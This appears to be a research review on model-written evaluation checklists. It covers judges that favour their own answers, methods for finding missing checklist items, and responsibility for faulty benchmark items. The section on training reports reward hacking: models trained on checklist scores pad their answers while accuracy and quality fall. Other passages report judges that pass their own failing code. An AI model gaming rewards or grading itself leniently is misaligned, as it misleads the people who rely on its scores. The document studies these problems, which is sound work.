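Research on tests written by models comes closer, because one model writes and another answers. In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models write tests in mathematics and language understanding, with answer keys, and then had every model take every test. They divided each model's score by the average score on that test, and compared this ratio with the model's ratio on a test written by people. The ratio was higher on a model's own test than on the human-written one, by 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding, or roughly 10 and 6 per cent of an average score.

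The researchers then measured three possible sources of the advantage separately. The effects overlap, so they don't add up to the total.

| Source of the advantage | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the answer key that the model repeats | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Choice of questions | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Wording of the questions | 0.021 | 0.006 |

Choosing the questions is the closest parallel to omitting checklist items, because a model that avoids topics it is bad at leaves its weaknesses untested. This effect was small. Most of the model's advantage on its own test came from wrong answer keys, where the model gives the same wrong answer when writing the key and when taking the test, and gets a point for it.

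A model can also write a checklist item that states a wrong value. If it has the wrong closing time for the old town's main church, six instead of four, it may write an item requiring a visit before six, and its own plan for a visit at five will pass. The checklist addresses the requirement, but the wrong item hides the failure just as well as a missing one would. In fields where items have to state facts, wrong values may be a bigger danger of self-written checklists than missing items.

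These results don't transfer directly to open-ended tasks, because the questions had single correct answers. The researchers also used o3-mini in place of human annotators when they measured the effect of question choice. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, found a similar advantage in translation, where each model ranked itself first on a benchmark it had generated and graded. The test material and the grading each contributed to the advantage, and combining them made it larger.

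### A judge that favours its own answers

The judge's contribution has a separate place in the formula. Let m(r) be the chance that the judge answers yes to an item that the answer actually violates. The average rate of undetected failures is then:

E[ab] + E[(1 − a)bm]

The first part comes from missing items, and the second from items the judge wrongly passes. With the shared blind spots in the table of examples and m = 0.2 throughout, the total is 0.13 + 0.2 × (0.30 − 0.13), or about 0.16. If the judge is more lenient with its own answers, m rises, but the checklist's coverage stays the same.

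Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured this leniency using twelve models both to write answers and to judge them. For each judge, they calculated how often it passed items that the answers had actually failed. They divided this rate for the judge's own answers by the rate for answers from unrelated models, so a ratio above 1 means self-preference. None of the judges wrote the items, so the results don't measure coverage.

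On IFEval, where a program can verify each item (for example, "no commas"), eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but the researchers count only two as statistically significant. The ratios were much larger on LiveCodeBench, where the judge had to decide whether code would pass particular tests. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failing code as that of unrelated models, but 97 per cent of its verdicts were correct, so the ratio exaggerates the practical effect of its mistakes. When the researchers grouped the cases by how hard they were to judge, GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups, and zero in the easiest.

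The researchers conclude that difficulty doesn't explain the bias. A shared error might explain it without any favouritism. If GPT-5 misunderstands a programming problem, it writes faulty code, and the same misunderstanding may lead it to judge that code correct. Kim and colleagues describe this in multiple-choice grading, where a judge without an answer key marks a wrong answer correct if it would have given that answer itself. A checklist writer can share a blind spot with the evaluated model in the same way.

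Results were less uniform on HealthBench, whose checklist items were written by physicians. The judges were compared with the majority verdict of five models, not of physicians. Six judges were significantly more lenient with their own answers, and four were significantly stricter. GPT-5 raised its own score by about 4.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with how it scored other models, and the small model Gemma 3 4B raised its own by almost 11.

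Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, found no preference of this kind. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations and graded all the answers. These were the average marks, as shares of full marks:

| Judge | GPT-5.6 Luna's answers | Claude Sonnet 5's answers |
|---|---|---|
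| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.874 | 0.886 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.861 | 0.864 |

Both judges gave Claude's answers slightly higher marks, and the GPT judge did so by more than the Claude judge.

The two studies' results may differ because Lin's judges had an official answer for most of the questions. When Lin removed the detailed criteria from twelve of the questions but kept any official answer, the judges agreed as well as before. When he removed the official answer too, a measure of their agreement (on which 1 is perfect) fell from 0.888 to 0.628, and marks rose by 0.074. Without an answer key to compare against, a judge has to rely on its own view of what is right, so shared errors can affect its marks. Lin's study is small, with only one model per family and no human graders, so it can't rule out a modest bias.

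A judge may also react to being told who wrote an answer. In the story experiment, Chae and colleagues had the ten models rate each other's selections without names. No self-preference remained after the analysis adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that put at least 81 per cent of their ratings on two neighbouring points of the scale. But judges rated a selection 0.29 to 0.57 points higher on a seven-point scale when told it was their own than when told another model had made it, whether or not the label was true.

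Replacing self-evaluation with a judge from the same model family may not reduce bias. In *CSWBench* (2026), a benchmark of creative writing that mixes languages, a comparison with human ratings suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol overrated its own texts and those of two other GPT models to about the same degree. Removing the GPT judge's scores for all GPT texts didn't change the models' ranking, so the bias didn't affect the main result.

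### The test that would settle it

A direct test would have every model answer the same set of tasks and write a checklist for each one. Experts who haven't seen the checklists would then read the answers and record each failure. For each failure, people would decide which checklists have an item that would catch it if a judge applied the item correctly. Having people make this decision keeps self-preference out of the result.

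Here are invented results for two models:

| Checklist writer | Share of model A's failures missed | Share of model B's failures missed |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 45% | 35% |
| Model B | 55% | 55% |

On average, the checklists miss 50 per cent of the writer's own failures and 45 per cent of the other model's. The 5-point difference is the part of the blind spot that comes from using the same model in both roles, because differences in the writers' general ability cancel out, as do differences in how obscure each model's failures are. The full grid is needed to see that A's own checklist is still the better choice for evaluating model A, since it misses 45 per cent of A's failures while B's misses 55.

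The test would need a lot of expert time. With miss rates around 50 per cent, having an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 5-point difference would require roughly 1,600 failures by the checklist writers themselves and as many by other models, if the failures are independent. Failures in the same task usually aren't independent, which raises the number, but checking every failure against every checklist lowers it. The checklists would also have to be similar in length. Experts overlook failures too, but if two of them read each answer separately, capture-recapture could roughly estimate how many were overlooked. Adding human checklist writers to the grid would show whether people share the models' blind spots.

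No published study appears to have fully tested whether a model's checklist misses the model's own failures. The judges in RubricBench wrote their own checklists, but they used them to compare existing pairs of answers, not to find failures in their own answers. *Writer-R1* (2026) gave six models checklists from different sources as feedback on their texts. Three DeepSeek models revised slightly better with checklists from the model Kimi K2 than with human-curated ones. DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, scored 0.855 against 0.824. However, an automatic critic scored the revisions, and a better revision doesn't show which failures a checklist had missed.

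The medical study by Skalnes and colleagues comes closest to a crossed test. Three models wrote checklists, but a fourth, GPT-5.6-Terra, wrote the answers in the main analysis, so no model's checklist was used on its own answers. The researchers also edited the answers one item at a time. When GPT-5.6-Terra corrected an answer that had failed a generated item, 82 to 87 per cent of the corrections did not make it meet any more items on the physicians' list. When the researchers made an answer fail a generated item that it had passed, 47 to 57 per cent of the edits did not change the physicians' verdicts. The failures that models' checklists identify therefore mostly differ from those that physicians identify, even when one model writes the checklist and another writes the answers. If a model's checklist misses many of the failures that experts find in that model's answers, this does not prove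 that the model has a particular blind spot for its own failures, because another model's checklist might miss just as many.

The same set-up could provide a version of the test that takes less work. If GPT-5.6-Terra also wrote checklists for the 105 questions and the other three models also answered them, each of the four models' checklists could be tested on all four models' answers. The physicians' items that each answer fails could stand in for expert-found failures. This test would leave out any failure that the physicians hadn't anticipated, such as most invented studies and wrong thresholds, but it would give a first estimate of how much worse a model's checklist is at finding the model's own mistakes.

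## Ways to find and add missing questions

A checklist writer who has overlooked a requirement rarely finds it by trying again. On RubricBench, neither extra samples nor repeated self-revision helped much. More promising methods give the writer new material, such as expert checklists for similar tasks, a clinical guideline, answers of different quality, or a bad answer that gets full marks under the current checklist. The material largely determines which omissions the writer can find.

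### Borrowing from experts and guidelines

*RubricRAG* needs a collection of tasks that already have expert checklists. For a new task, a search model finds the most similar tasks in it (20 for HealthBench and 5 for ResearchRubrics). Qwen3-14B receives these tasks with their checklists and writes a weighted checklist for the new task.

The next table shows how similar the results are to the expert checklist for the same task, as an F1 score from 0 to 1. A small model rated the similarity of pairs of items, and only each item's highest rating counted. The averages of these ratings over the two lists serve as recall and precision.

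| Material besides the task | Reasoning before writing | HealthBench (300 questions) | HealthBench (hard questions) | ResearchRubrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 0.521 | 0.474 | 0.514 |
| Checklists for random tasks | Yes | 0.548 | 0.505 | 0.501 |
| Checklists for similar tasks | Yes | 0.558 | 0.514 | 0.523 |
| Checklists for similar tasks | No | 0.567 | 0.523 | 0.576 |

The fairest comparison is among the first three rows. On HealthBench, random examples account for most of the gain, presumably because they show the model what an expert's items look like. On ResearchRubrics, retrieval improves on the task alone by only 0.009. The larger gain in the last row may come from turning off reasoning.

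In one HealthBench question, a woman is in labour at a rural health post without a surgery unit and asks what to do if there are complications. The physicians' items include specific advice, such as raising the hips if the umbilical cord slips out and not pushing it back in. Given only the task, Qwen3-14B wrote mostly general items about urgency and safety. When it was also given retrieved checklists, it added items on preparing for transport and monitoring mother and baby, but still none about the cord. Three of its twelve items concern transfer to a better-equipped hospital, so an answer that leaves this out misses 20 points and gets a 10-point penalty.

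The checklist written from the task alone also deducts points for good behaviour in five of its ten items. One takes 5 points from an answer that "avoids suggesting any home management of complications". The deductions and rewards each total 17 points, so an answer that does everything right scores zero. The checklist written with retrieval has one such item. If this mistake is common, it would explain why physicians' answers averaged −0.035 under checklists written from the task alone and 0.366 under the physicians' own checklists. Retrieval raised the rank correlation between the two sets of scores from 0.426 to 0.545, but some of that improvement may come from correct signs rather than better coverage.

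Retrieved checklists can also pass on their faults. The physicians' list for the labour question gives 7 points for saying that light pressure may help a slow labour but deducts 10 for recommending light abdominal pressure.

*GAPS* draws its items from a clinical guideline on lung cancer and related evidence. An AI agent breaks each question into the patient group, the treatment, the alternative and the outcome. It looks up the relevant passages, writes a full answer and extracts items from it, with citations. The first release has 1,691 items for 92 questions, averaging about 12 on content and 7 on safety per question.

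A guideline can supply the exact thresholds that physicians' checklists often lacked in the planted-error tests, but it is less likely to mention that a patient can't travel to the hospital or has misunderstood the diagnosis. The benchmark can't show how much this matters, because its questions come from the same evidence as the items, and the researchers excluded cases that the evidence didn't support. The benchmark also classifies about a quarter of the content items as "nice-to-have", and these are over-specifications if they count towards a pass mark.

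### Comparing better and worse answers

In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) give a model a task with a preferred and a rejected answer. The model writes a checklist of "hard rules" for what the task states and "principles" for the less obvious qualities that make one answer better. The same model then judges the pair with the checklist, and the researchers discard the checklist if the model picks the rejected answer. They use the remaining checklists to train a smaller model that writes checklists from the task alone.

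When Qwen-3-8B wrote its own checklists and judged with them, its accuracy over ten sets of answer pairs averaged 57.7 per cent before training and 70.1 per cent after. Liu and colleagues trained the judge as well as the checklist writer, so the gain doesn't show how much the checklists improved.

Comparing answers can reveal a requirement only if the answers differ on it. If a model violates the requirement with probability p, independently in each answer, then two answers differ on it with probability 2p(1 − p). For n answers, the probability that at least one meets the requirement and at least one violates it is 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ.

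| Chance of a violation | Two answers differ | Eight answers include both |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 34% |
| 50% | 50% | 99% |
| 90% | 18% | 57% |
| 99% | 2% | 8% |

Comparing a model's answers with each other therefore works best for finding requirements that the model meets about half the time. It seldom reveals requirements that the model almost always violates, even though checklist items for those would catch the most failures. Adding answers from other models helps only to the extent that those models fail on different requirements.

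Checking items against the preference doesn't remove needless ones. If the preferred tour happens to visit the City Museum and the rejected one doesn't, an item that requires a museum visit favours the preferred tour and stays on the list.

If a pair of answers contains a good one and a bad one, the differences are obvious, and the resulting items may not help to rank two good answers. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that checklists for training must distinguish excellent answers from merely great ones, but models rarely produce such answers before training.

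### Looking for bad answers with full marks

A model can look for gaps in a checklist by trying to write a bad answer that the checklist accepts. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. In the first, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but puts the city in Asia, and it gets full marks because the checklist covers only the capital. In the second, an answer explains the mathematical term "convergence" wrongly but still passes, because the checklist's item on the definition is too vague to rule out the error.

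Their method, RubricArmor, works as follows:

1. A model drafts a checklist from the task.
2. An attacker writes an answer that should meet every item but has a serious defect, and names the defect.
3. A judge grades the answer. The attack fails unless the answer gets full marks.
4. A second judge decides whether the defect is really there and substantially lowers the answer's quality.
5. If so, a repairer revises the checklist. The revision stands only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer agrees that the valid items are intact.
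6. The cycle starts again, with a record of earlier attacks and repairs. It ends after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted revision.

Yang and colleagues tested the checklists on nine sets of answer pairs. Accuracy at picking the better answer was 70.1 per cent with the initial drafts and 77.1 per cent with the repaired ones. The best competing method, from *Chasing the Tail*, reached 74.0 per cent. Most of the improvement depended on the attacker writing an answer with a planted defect. Accuracy was 71.7 per cent when the attacker only described possible defects, and 72.8 per cent when it wrote answers without planting one.

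The checklists hardly grew (from an average of 4.36 items to 4.66 on one group of tasks), so most repairs probably made existing items more exact. Accuracy on those tasks rose by 11.5 percentage points when Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite wrote the checklists, but by only 0.9 points when the stronger GLM-5.1 wrote them.

RubricArmor has two weaknesses that don't show in the overall figures. First, a revision has to lower a bad answer's score but doesn't have to preserve a good answer's full marks, so only the reviewer guards against over-specification. In the test where the attacker only described defects, accuracy on one set of difficult chats fell from 74.7 to 69.1 per cent. The researchers suspect that repairs for unconfirmed defects penalised valid answers. Second, the same model acts as attacker, second judge, repairer and reviewer. If it can't recognise an error, it can't deliberately plant or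 confirm it.

### What an omission does in training

An omission can do more harm when the checklist score is a training reward. Suppose a model is trained to plan walking tours with a checklist that has an item on fitting four sights into three hours but none on rest breaks. Breaks take time, so plans without them meet that item more easily and get more reward. Training would then teach the model to leave out breaks, even if it included them before.

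In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions, using model-written checklists from RubricHub. To limit the influence of judging errors, they chose GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, which agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 92 per cent of item verdicts. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of the questions when it used the checklists to compare answers, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent when it judged without them.

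The panel also rated the answers on seven-point scales. Completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10, conciseness by 2.91 and overall quality by 1.02.

The checklists' content suggests a reason. Items that reward an answer for including something carried 90.2 per cent of the weight, while items that check correctness or forbid something carried 8.6 per cent. Training raised the share of inclusion items that answers met from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, but the share met in the second group fell slightly, from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent. A writer can list facts that belong in an answer, but not every way it might be false or bloated. Mahmoud and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational. They also trained only one model per set-up, and the drop in overall quality was much smaller in science, at 0.31 points.

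Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, came closer to testing the cause by changing the reward. They trained the same model on the same medical questions. GPT-5.4 compared its answers with the untrained model's, without a checklist:

| Reward | Trained model preferred | Checklist score | Length relative to untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist score | 3.1% | 35.7% | 3.8 times |
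| With two general items on accuracy and padding | 4.3% | 37.6% | 3.5 times |
| With new items added during training | 10.6% | 38.7% | 3.6 times |
| Checklist score combined with precision (FORK) | 68.0% | 32.5% | 1.5 times |

The untrained model's checklist score was 22.6 per cent. Adding items barely helped, although the two general items covered the faults that training had introduced. A likely reason is that each is a single yes-or-no question about the whole answer. If an answer has ten false claims, correcting nine of them still doesn't earn the point for accuracy.

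FORK instead divides the answer into sentences and checks each one, so nobody has to list the possible errors in advance. Precision is the share of sentences that are true and contribute enough to meeting the checklist's items. The reward is the harmonic mean of precision and the checklist score. A long answer with a checklist score of 0.60 and a precision of 0.25 earns 0.35, while a shorter one with a checklist score of 0.50 and a precision of 0.60 earns 0.55.

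But this reward can make other omissions worse. If the checklist has no item on rest breaks, a sentence about a café stop matches no item and counts as padding. The sentence wouldn't affect the score under an ordinary checklist, but FORK encourages the model to delete it. Rewarding precision helps reduce falsehood and repetition, but the checklist still has to cover what the user needs.

The percentages in the table also depend on how the researchers prompted GPT-5.4. One variant of FORK won 20.7 per cent of comparisons under the prompt used for the table and 88.6 per cent under another. Ryu and colleagues left the plain checklist reward out of the comparison under the second prompt, so the 3.1 per cent for that reward may exaggerate the harm.

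RubricArmor's results suggest that better checklists also help in training. Yang and colleagues trained three small models with five kinds of model-written checklists, and RubricArmor's gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures. On the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, the weakest model's win rate rose from 15.6 to 24.3 per cent with RubricArmor's checklists, compared with 18.2 per cent with the initial drafts. For the strongest model, the advantage over the drafts was only 0.7 points.

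### Adding and pruning in rounds

*Rubricon* combines several ways of finding omissions and then removes items that seem harmful. The table shows one round. For each checklist, the last column gives the average correlation between its ranking of eight models' answers to the same task and the ranking from experts' checklists.

| Step | What happens | Average items | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
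| Draft | GPT-5.1 writes five checklists | 20.6 | 0.359 |
| Select | The draft that best separates a strong model's answers from a weak model's goes forward | 20.6 | 0.364 |
| Fill gaps | GPT-5.1 adds items from the other four drafts | 23.9 | 0.362 |
| Check the task | It adds stated requirements that the items don't fully cover | 24.6 | 0.362 |
| Probe with bad answers | It adds items for defects in deliberately poor answers | 28.3 | 0.388 |
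| Probe for completeness | It adds items for what is missing from an answer written to meet every item | 31.0 | 0.395 |
| Prune | Items that favour the weak model or that an evasive answer can meet drop out | 26.7 | 0.408 |

Borrowing from the other drafts didn't help, which fits the poor results of extra sampling. The search for stated requirements added less than one item per task. Nearly all the gain from adding items came from the two steps that examine new answers.

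A second round raised the correlation with the experts' rankings to 0.428, compared with 0.393 for the best competing method. It ranged across the four benchmarks from 0.385 for consumer questions to 0.516 for finance and law, and even the highest figure leaves much disagreement with the experts.

The improvement after pruning suggests that some of the items were harmful. Adding items can easily raise both coverage and over-specification. Suppose a task has 25 requirements and a checklist covers 15, with one item each. A model adds ten items, eight for missing requirements and two that are needless. Coverage rises from 60 to 92 per cent. If a flawless answer meets each needless item half the time, its average score drops from 100 to 96 per cent. If an answer must meet every item to pass, the flawless answer passes only a quarter of the time.

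The pruning rule can also remove good items. It discards an item if the weak model, Llama-3.1-8B, meets it clearly more often than the strong one, GPT-5.1. That is usually a sign of a bad item, but it can also mean that GPT-5.1 has a weakness. If GPT-5.1 tended to plan tours with too few rest breaks and Llama didn't, the rule would delete the item on rest breaks. Since GPT-5.1 also writes the checklists, the rule could leave them missing the same things that the model's answers miss.

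When the researchers used the checklists to train Qwen3.5-9B on HealthBench questions, its score on the physicians' checklists rose by 20.5 per cent. It scored 0.03 points higher (on a scale from 0 to 1) than the same model trained with the best competing method. But this test also relies on checklists, so it could miss the kind of decline that Mahmoud and colleagues found when their panel judged without a checklist.

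### Drafts by models, revision by experts

*Rubricon* recommends that experts always review its checklists. *Xpertbench* made this review part of its procedure. Every expert started from a model's draft, developed the items, labelled each one essential, important or optional, and weighted it from 1 to 10.

A second expert then checked whether every item was accurate, clear, limited to a single point and properly weighted. Senior experts also inspected about 30 per cent of the tasks for consistency and to see whether the items fit the task and a judge could apply them. None of these checks specifically covers missing items, so an omission in the draft may well survive unless the first expert notices it.

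The draft might make that less likely, as the finished lists may have done for the auditors of Claw-Eval. Anchoring is psychologists' term for people's tendency to stay too close to a starting point. But the draft also saves the expert from writing out the obvious requirements, which may leave more time for the rest. The benchmark can't show which effect is stronger, because it has no group of experts who worked without a draft.

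Researchers could randomly assign experts to revise a draft checklist or write their own for the same tasks. They would first delete from the drafts a few requirements that other experts consider essential. If 60 per cent of the experts without a draft included a deleted requirement but only 30 per cent of those with a draft restored it, the draft would have anchored the experts who revised it. The researchers could also count the needless items that these experts left in.

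Until such results exist, it seems safer to have experts list their own requirements before they see the draft. This takes longer, but it keeps the draft from limiting what they think of at first. It also produces the two separate lists needed for a capture-recapture estimate.

### Which omissions each method can reach

| Method | Can find | Tends to leave |
|---|---|---|
| *RubricRAG* | Requirements that experts listed for similar tasks | Details particular to the new task |
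| *GAPS* | Documented medical standards | Needs that the guideline doesn't address |
| OpenRubrics | Requirements that only the better answer meets | Requirements that both answers violate |
| RubricArmor | Defects that a model can plant and recognise | Errors that the model believes to be true |
| *Rubricon* | Stated requirements and defects in its test answers | Weaknesses peculiar to the strong model |
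| *Xpertbench* | Gaps that an expert notices in a draft | Gaps that neither the model nor the expert notices |

Retrieval would find the problem with the six-lane road if an expert had once written an item on busy roads for another tour, and contrast would find it if one of the sampled plans used a footbridge. RubricArmor's attacker would have to generate the traffic objection on its own. An expert who knows the town would probably object at once. The café that closed last year is harder to catch, because the plan looks faultless to anyone who doesn't know about the closure. Finding it takes local knowledge or a web search, like the one that caught most of the planted medical errors.

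## Who is responsible when a question is wrong

It is often unclear who should decide to check whether the café is still open. Six parties are involved in taking an evaluation from an idea to a decision based on its score, and each knows something the others don't.

| Party | What it could have known | What it could have corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever commissions the evaluation | What the score is for and whom a bad answer could hurt | The brief and the budget |
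| Checklist writer | What the subject requires | The items |
| Reviewer | Which requirements a second reading of the task turns up | Bad items, and omissions if the review covers them |
| Publisher | How the list came about, and what users complain of | Later versions, and warnings about gaps |
| Developer who reports the score | What its model's answers look like, including poor ones with full marks | What it claims on the strength of the score |
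| Person who relies on the score | Their own circumstances | The decision |

Exam organisations make similar distinctions. *The Responsibilities of Test Sponsors, Test Developers, Test Administrators, and Test Takers* makes the sponsor responsible for policy and for setting the test's purpose and specifications, which the developer must meet. A checklist writer can therefore follow a brief faithfully and still leave a gap, because the gap was in the brief. Allalouf (2025), in a training module on quality control in testing, warns that production processes are prone to error when each stage depends heavily on the one before. For example, a reviewer who receives only the finished items cannot tell that the brief was wrong.

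One party may cause an error in a checklist, another may have a duty to find it, and a third may have to answer for the harm. Suppose a guide writes an item that requires a tour to reach a museum at nine, when it opens, and a year later the museum changes its opening time to ten. The item was right when the guide wrote it, and she has no duty to keep checking the museum's hours. The publisher still distributes the checklist, so it has a duty to keep it up to date. If a care home follows the checklist and takes a group to a locked door at nine, the residents will complain to the care home, even though it neither wrote the item nor agreed to maintain it.

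### How educational testing divides the duties

The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), published by the American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education, is the established model for assigning this responsibility. Its opening chapter, *Validity*, makes the test developer and the test user jointly responsible for validation. For a checklist, the test developer is the publisher together with its writers and reviewers. The test user is anyone who draws a conclusion from the score, including an AI company that advertises it.

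The test developer has to say what the scores are supposed to mean, for whom and for what purpose, and to supply evidence for that interpretation. The user has to judge whether the evidence holds where they will use the test. A user who interprets the scores in a way the developer never validated has to justify the new interpretation, with new evidence if necessary. The developer has to warn users about common or likely interpretations that nobody has checked.

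Two of the standards apply directly to coverage. Standard 1.11 requires developers to describe and justify how they specified and generated the content, and its comment adds that they could indicate which areas of the subject the test leaves out. A publisher can only list the gaps it knows about, but even a short list ("does not check traffic or opening hours") would help the care home. Under Standard 1.9, a developer that relies on experts' opinions for validation should report how it chose the experts, what instructions they received, whether they decided independently, how far they agreed, and whether that agreement dates from before or after any discussion. *Claw-Eval* and *RubricBench* do not meet this standard because neither reports how far its experts agreed at first.

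The *Standards* treat validity as a property of an interpretation, not of the test itself. They accept that nearly every test leaves out something that some users want measured and includes something that others consider inappropriate. So if a company cites the score from a physician's two-item checklist as evidence that a whole answer is safe, the company, not the physician, is responsible for making the missing dosage item a serious omission.

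A test user can evaluate the evidence only if someone provides it. NCME's *Testing Standards* page, in its account of the 2014 revision, mentions a tension between proprietary algorithms and users' need to evaluate automated essay scoring. A private checklist applied by a private judge model puts the user in the same position, responsible for checking the evaluation but without the evidence to do so. It seems fair to hold the publisher more responsible in that case.

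The *Standards* are professional guidance, not a statute, and nothing obliges the publisher of an AI benchmark to follow them. Courts do consult them, however. *Results of NCME Survey on Revisions to the 2014 Standards* mentions citations in court cases and describes a revision in progress.

### One omission, followed through the chain twice

Suppose a tourist board commissions a checklist for comparing AI trip planners and states in its brief that most customers are over 75. A contracted guide writes four of the five walking-tour items needed. She leaves out rest breaks because every guide she knows stops for coffee without being told. A second guide confirms that the four items are accurate and clear, which are the only checks on the review form. A benchmark company publishes the list. An AI developer advertises its planner as safe for older travellers after it scores 1.00. A care home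 follows one of the planner's walking tours, and a resident collapses in the third hour.

The first guide caused the omission. The brief told her who the visitors were, so she also had a duty to think about what they would need. But one writer's oversight is easy to foresee, and the company could have planned for it. It designed a review that could find bad items but not missing ones, so most of the duty to find this error was the company's. The second guide followed the form. The tourist board supplied the decisive fact about age and could have asked to see the list before it came out.

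Responsibility for the resident's collapse is a separate question, because the claim that a plan with full marks was safe came from the AI developer and not from the checklist. Under the *Standards*, that claim would have needed its own evidence. The developer had the best access to such evidence, since it could read as many of its planner's tours as it liked and notice that none included time to sit down. The care home knew its residents and had the one-page plan in front of it. The developer and the care home should therefore answer for the harm before the guide does, although only she made the mistake in the checklist. If the developer had advertised only that its planner met four named requirements, the care home would bear more of the responsibility. A court might divide it differently.

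Suppose the guide had instead included the rest breaks and added the needless item on the City Museum. Nobody would collapse, but a rival developer would lose sales because its good planner skips the museum. That developer can look up which item it failed and complain. When an item is missing, the developers whose planners benefit have no reason to report it, and the people who could be hurt have probably never seen the checklist. Correcting a checklist only in response to complaints will therefore tend to remove needless items but leave omissions in place.

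In the second version, a language model writes the four items. An employee of the benchmark company gives the model the request and prompts it to list every stated constraint. The second guide approves the items with the same form as before, and everything else is unchanged.

Nobody can dismiss a model, sue it or ask it to make amends for a gap in its output, but several people can still answer for the gap. The employee chose a prompt that asked only for stated constraints. The company chose to use a model when published tests had already shown that models' checklists missed around half or more of what human writers asked for on hard tasks. It therefore had more reason to expect gaps than a company that relies on one guide, who may forget something the company didn't foresee.

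In the first version, someone was supposed to think about what a group of 75-year-olds needs and did it badly, but in the second version nobody had that job. The guide who approves the list is now the first person in the chain who knows the subject, but the form still covers only the items on the page. The duty to find omissions moves to her if the company tells her so, and if she knows the subject, has time to think and can send the list back. If she had to approve 200 lists in an eight-hour day, she would have less than two and a half minutes for each. The public would then know whom to blame from her signature, but the lists would be no better, and the company would still be responsible for finding omissions.

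The test publisher Pearson sells psychological tests to people with suitable credentials. Its policy makes a "Qualified User" responsible for all aspects of appropriate use, even when someone with less training administers or scores the test. A company could similarly appoint a qualified person to approve model-written checklists and take responsibility for them. Pearson's policy also benefits Pearson, since it places the responsibility on the customer.

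Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs AI benchmarks, is a real example of a candid approver. It assembled 68 open mathematical problems in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. Fifty of the statements came from an existing Google project, and Epoch AI had an AI system write the other 18. Lean checks a proof only against the statement as written, so even a perfect checker would not catch a wrong statement, just as a perfect judge would not make up for an item missing from a checklist. Epoch AI reports that the 18 statements passed its initial review, but also that its staff are not Lean experts and that errors may exist, so readers know who approved the statements and how far to trust that approval.

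Having a model write the list makes it harder to reconstruct what went wrong. A guide who wrote the list can give a reason, such as that everyone stops for coffee. If the company asks the model for its reasons afterwards, it will get a plausible answer that may have little to do with how the model produced the list. But the company can store the prompt, the model's version and every draft, which is a better record than most people keep of their own thinking.

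In training, a model may write thousands of checklists that nobody approves individually. Because there is no approver to take responsibility for a wrong question, it stays with whoever decided to train on unread checklists. That person can't read them all, but can have experts examine a random sample and have people compare the trained model's answers with the old model's without using a checklist.

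### Three public corrections

There appears to be no public record of anyone correcting an evaluation checklist and rescoring the models it had graded. The clinicians who prepared *JHealthBench-L* rewrote faulty HealthBench items for a Japanese version, but the original stayed the same. The best-documented corrections are to two sets of programming tasks and one set of mathematics problems. These use a program instead of a judge with a checklist. The program runs tests or compares the answer with a fixed one, so the errors came from whoever wrote the faulty tests and answers.

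OpenAI announced the first correction in February 2026, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, and the second in July, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The third is Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, from June 2026.

| Benchmark | Who wrote the questions | Who found the errors | What was done | Published scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
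| SWE-bench Verified | Programmers, for their own open-source projects | OpenAI and software engineers working with it | OpenAI advised developers to drop the benchmark | OpenAI stopped reporting them |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Programmers, for public and private projects | OpenAI, with AI agents and software engineers | OpenAI withdrew its recommendation | OpenAI advised care in reading them |
| FrontierMath | Mathematicians, for the benchmark | Epoch AI, with AI assistance and human review | Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12 | New scores on the corrected set, mostly similar in ranking |

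Each task in SWE-bench Verified asks a model to repair a fault in a program, given a description of the fault. Hidden tests check whether the repair works. The descriptions and tests come from the records of twelve open-source projects. A programmer who wrote a test to check one particular repair caused an error in a benchmark that didn't yet exist, and clearly had no duty to prevent it. That duty began with whoever turned the tests into an evaluation. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 tasks, with three engineers per task, and published the 500 it kept. OpenAI therefore reviewed the tasks, published the benchmark and, as a developer, reported its own models' scores on it.

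For the audit, at least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. OpenAI found material faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4 per cent). In 49 the tests required particular implementation details, in 26 they checked something that the description didn't specify, and seven had other faults. In one task the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct repair fails if it uses another name. In another, the tests check all three problems fixed by the original repair, but the description mentions only one. Both are over-specifications in the sense used for checklists.

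Three independent reviewers had let each of these tasks through, so the number of reviewers is not proof of quality, although the first review did remove many worse tasks. The auditors knew which 138 tasks to examine only because a strong model had failed them. This selection also limited what the audit could find. If a test is so lax that it accepts a faulty repair, models pass it, and the task never enters an audit of tasks that models fail. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often tests omit necessary checks.

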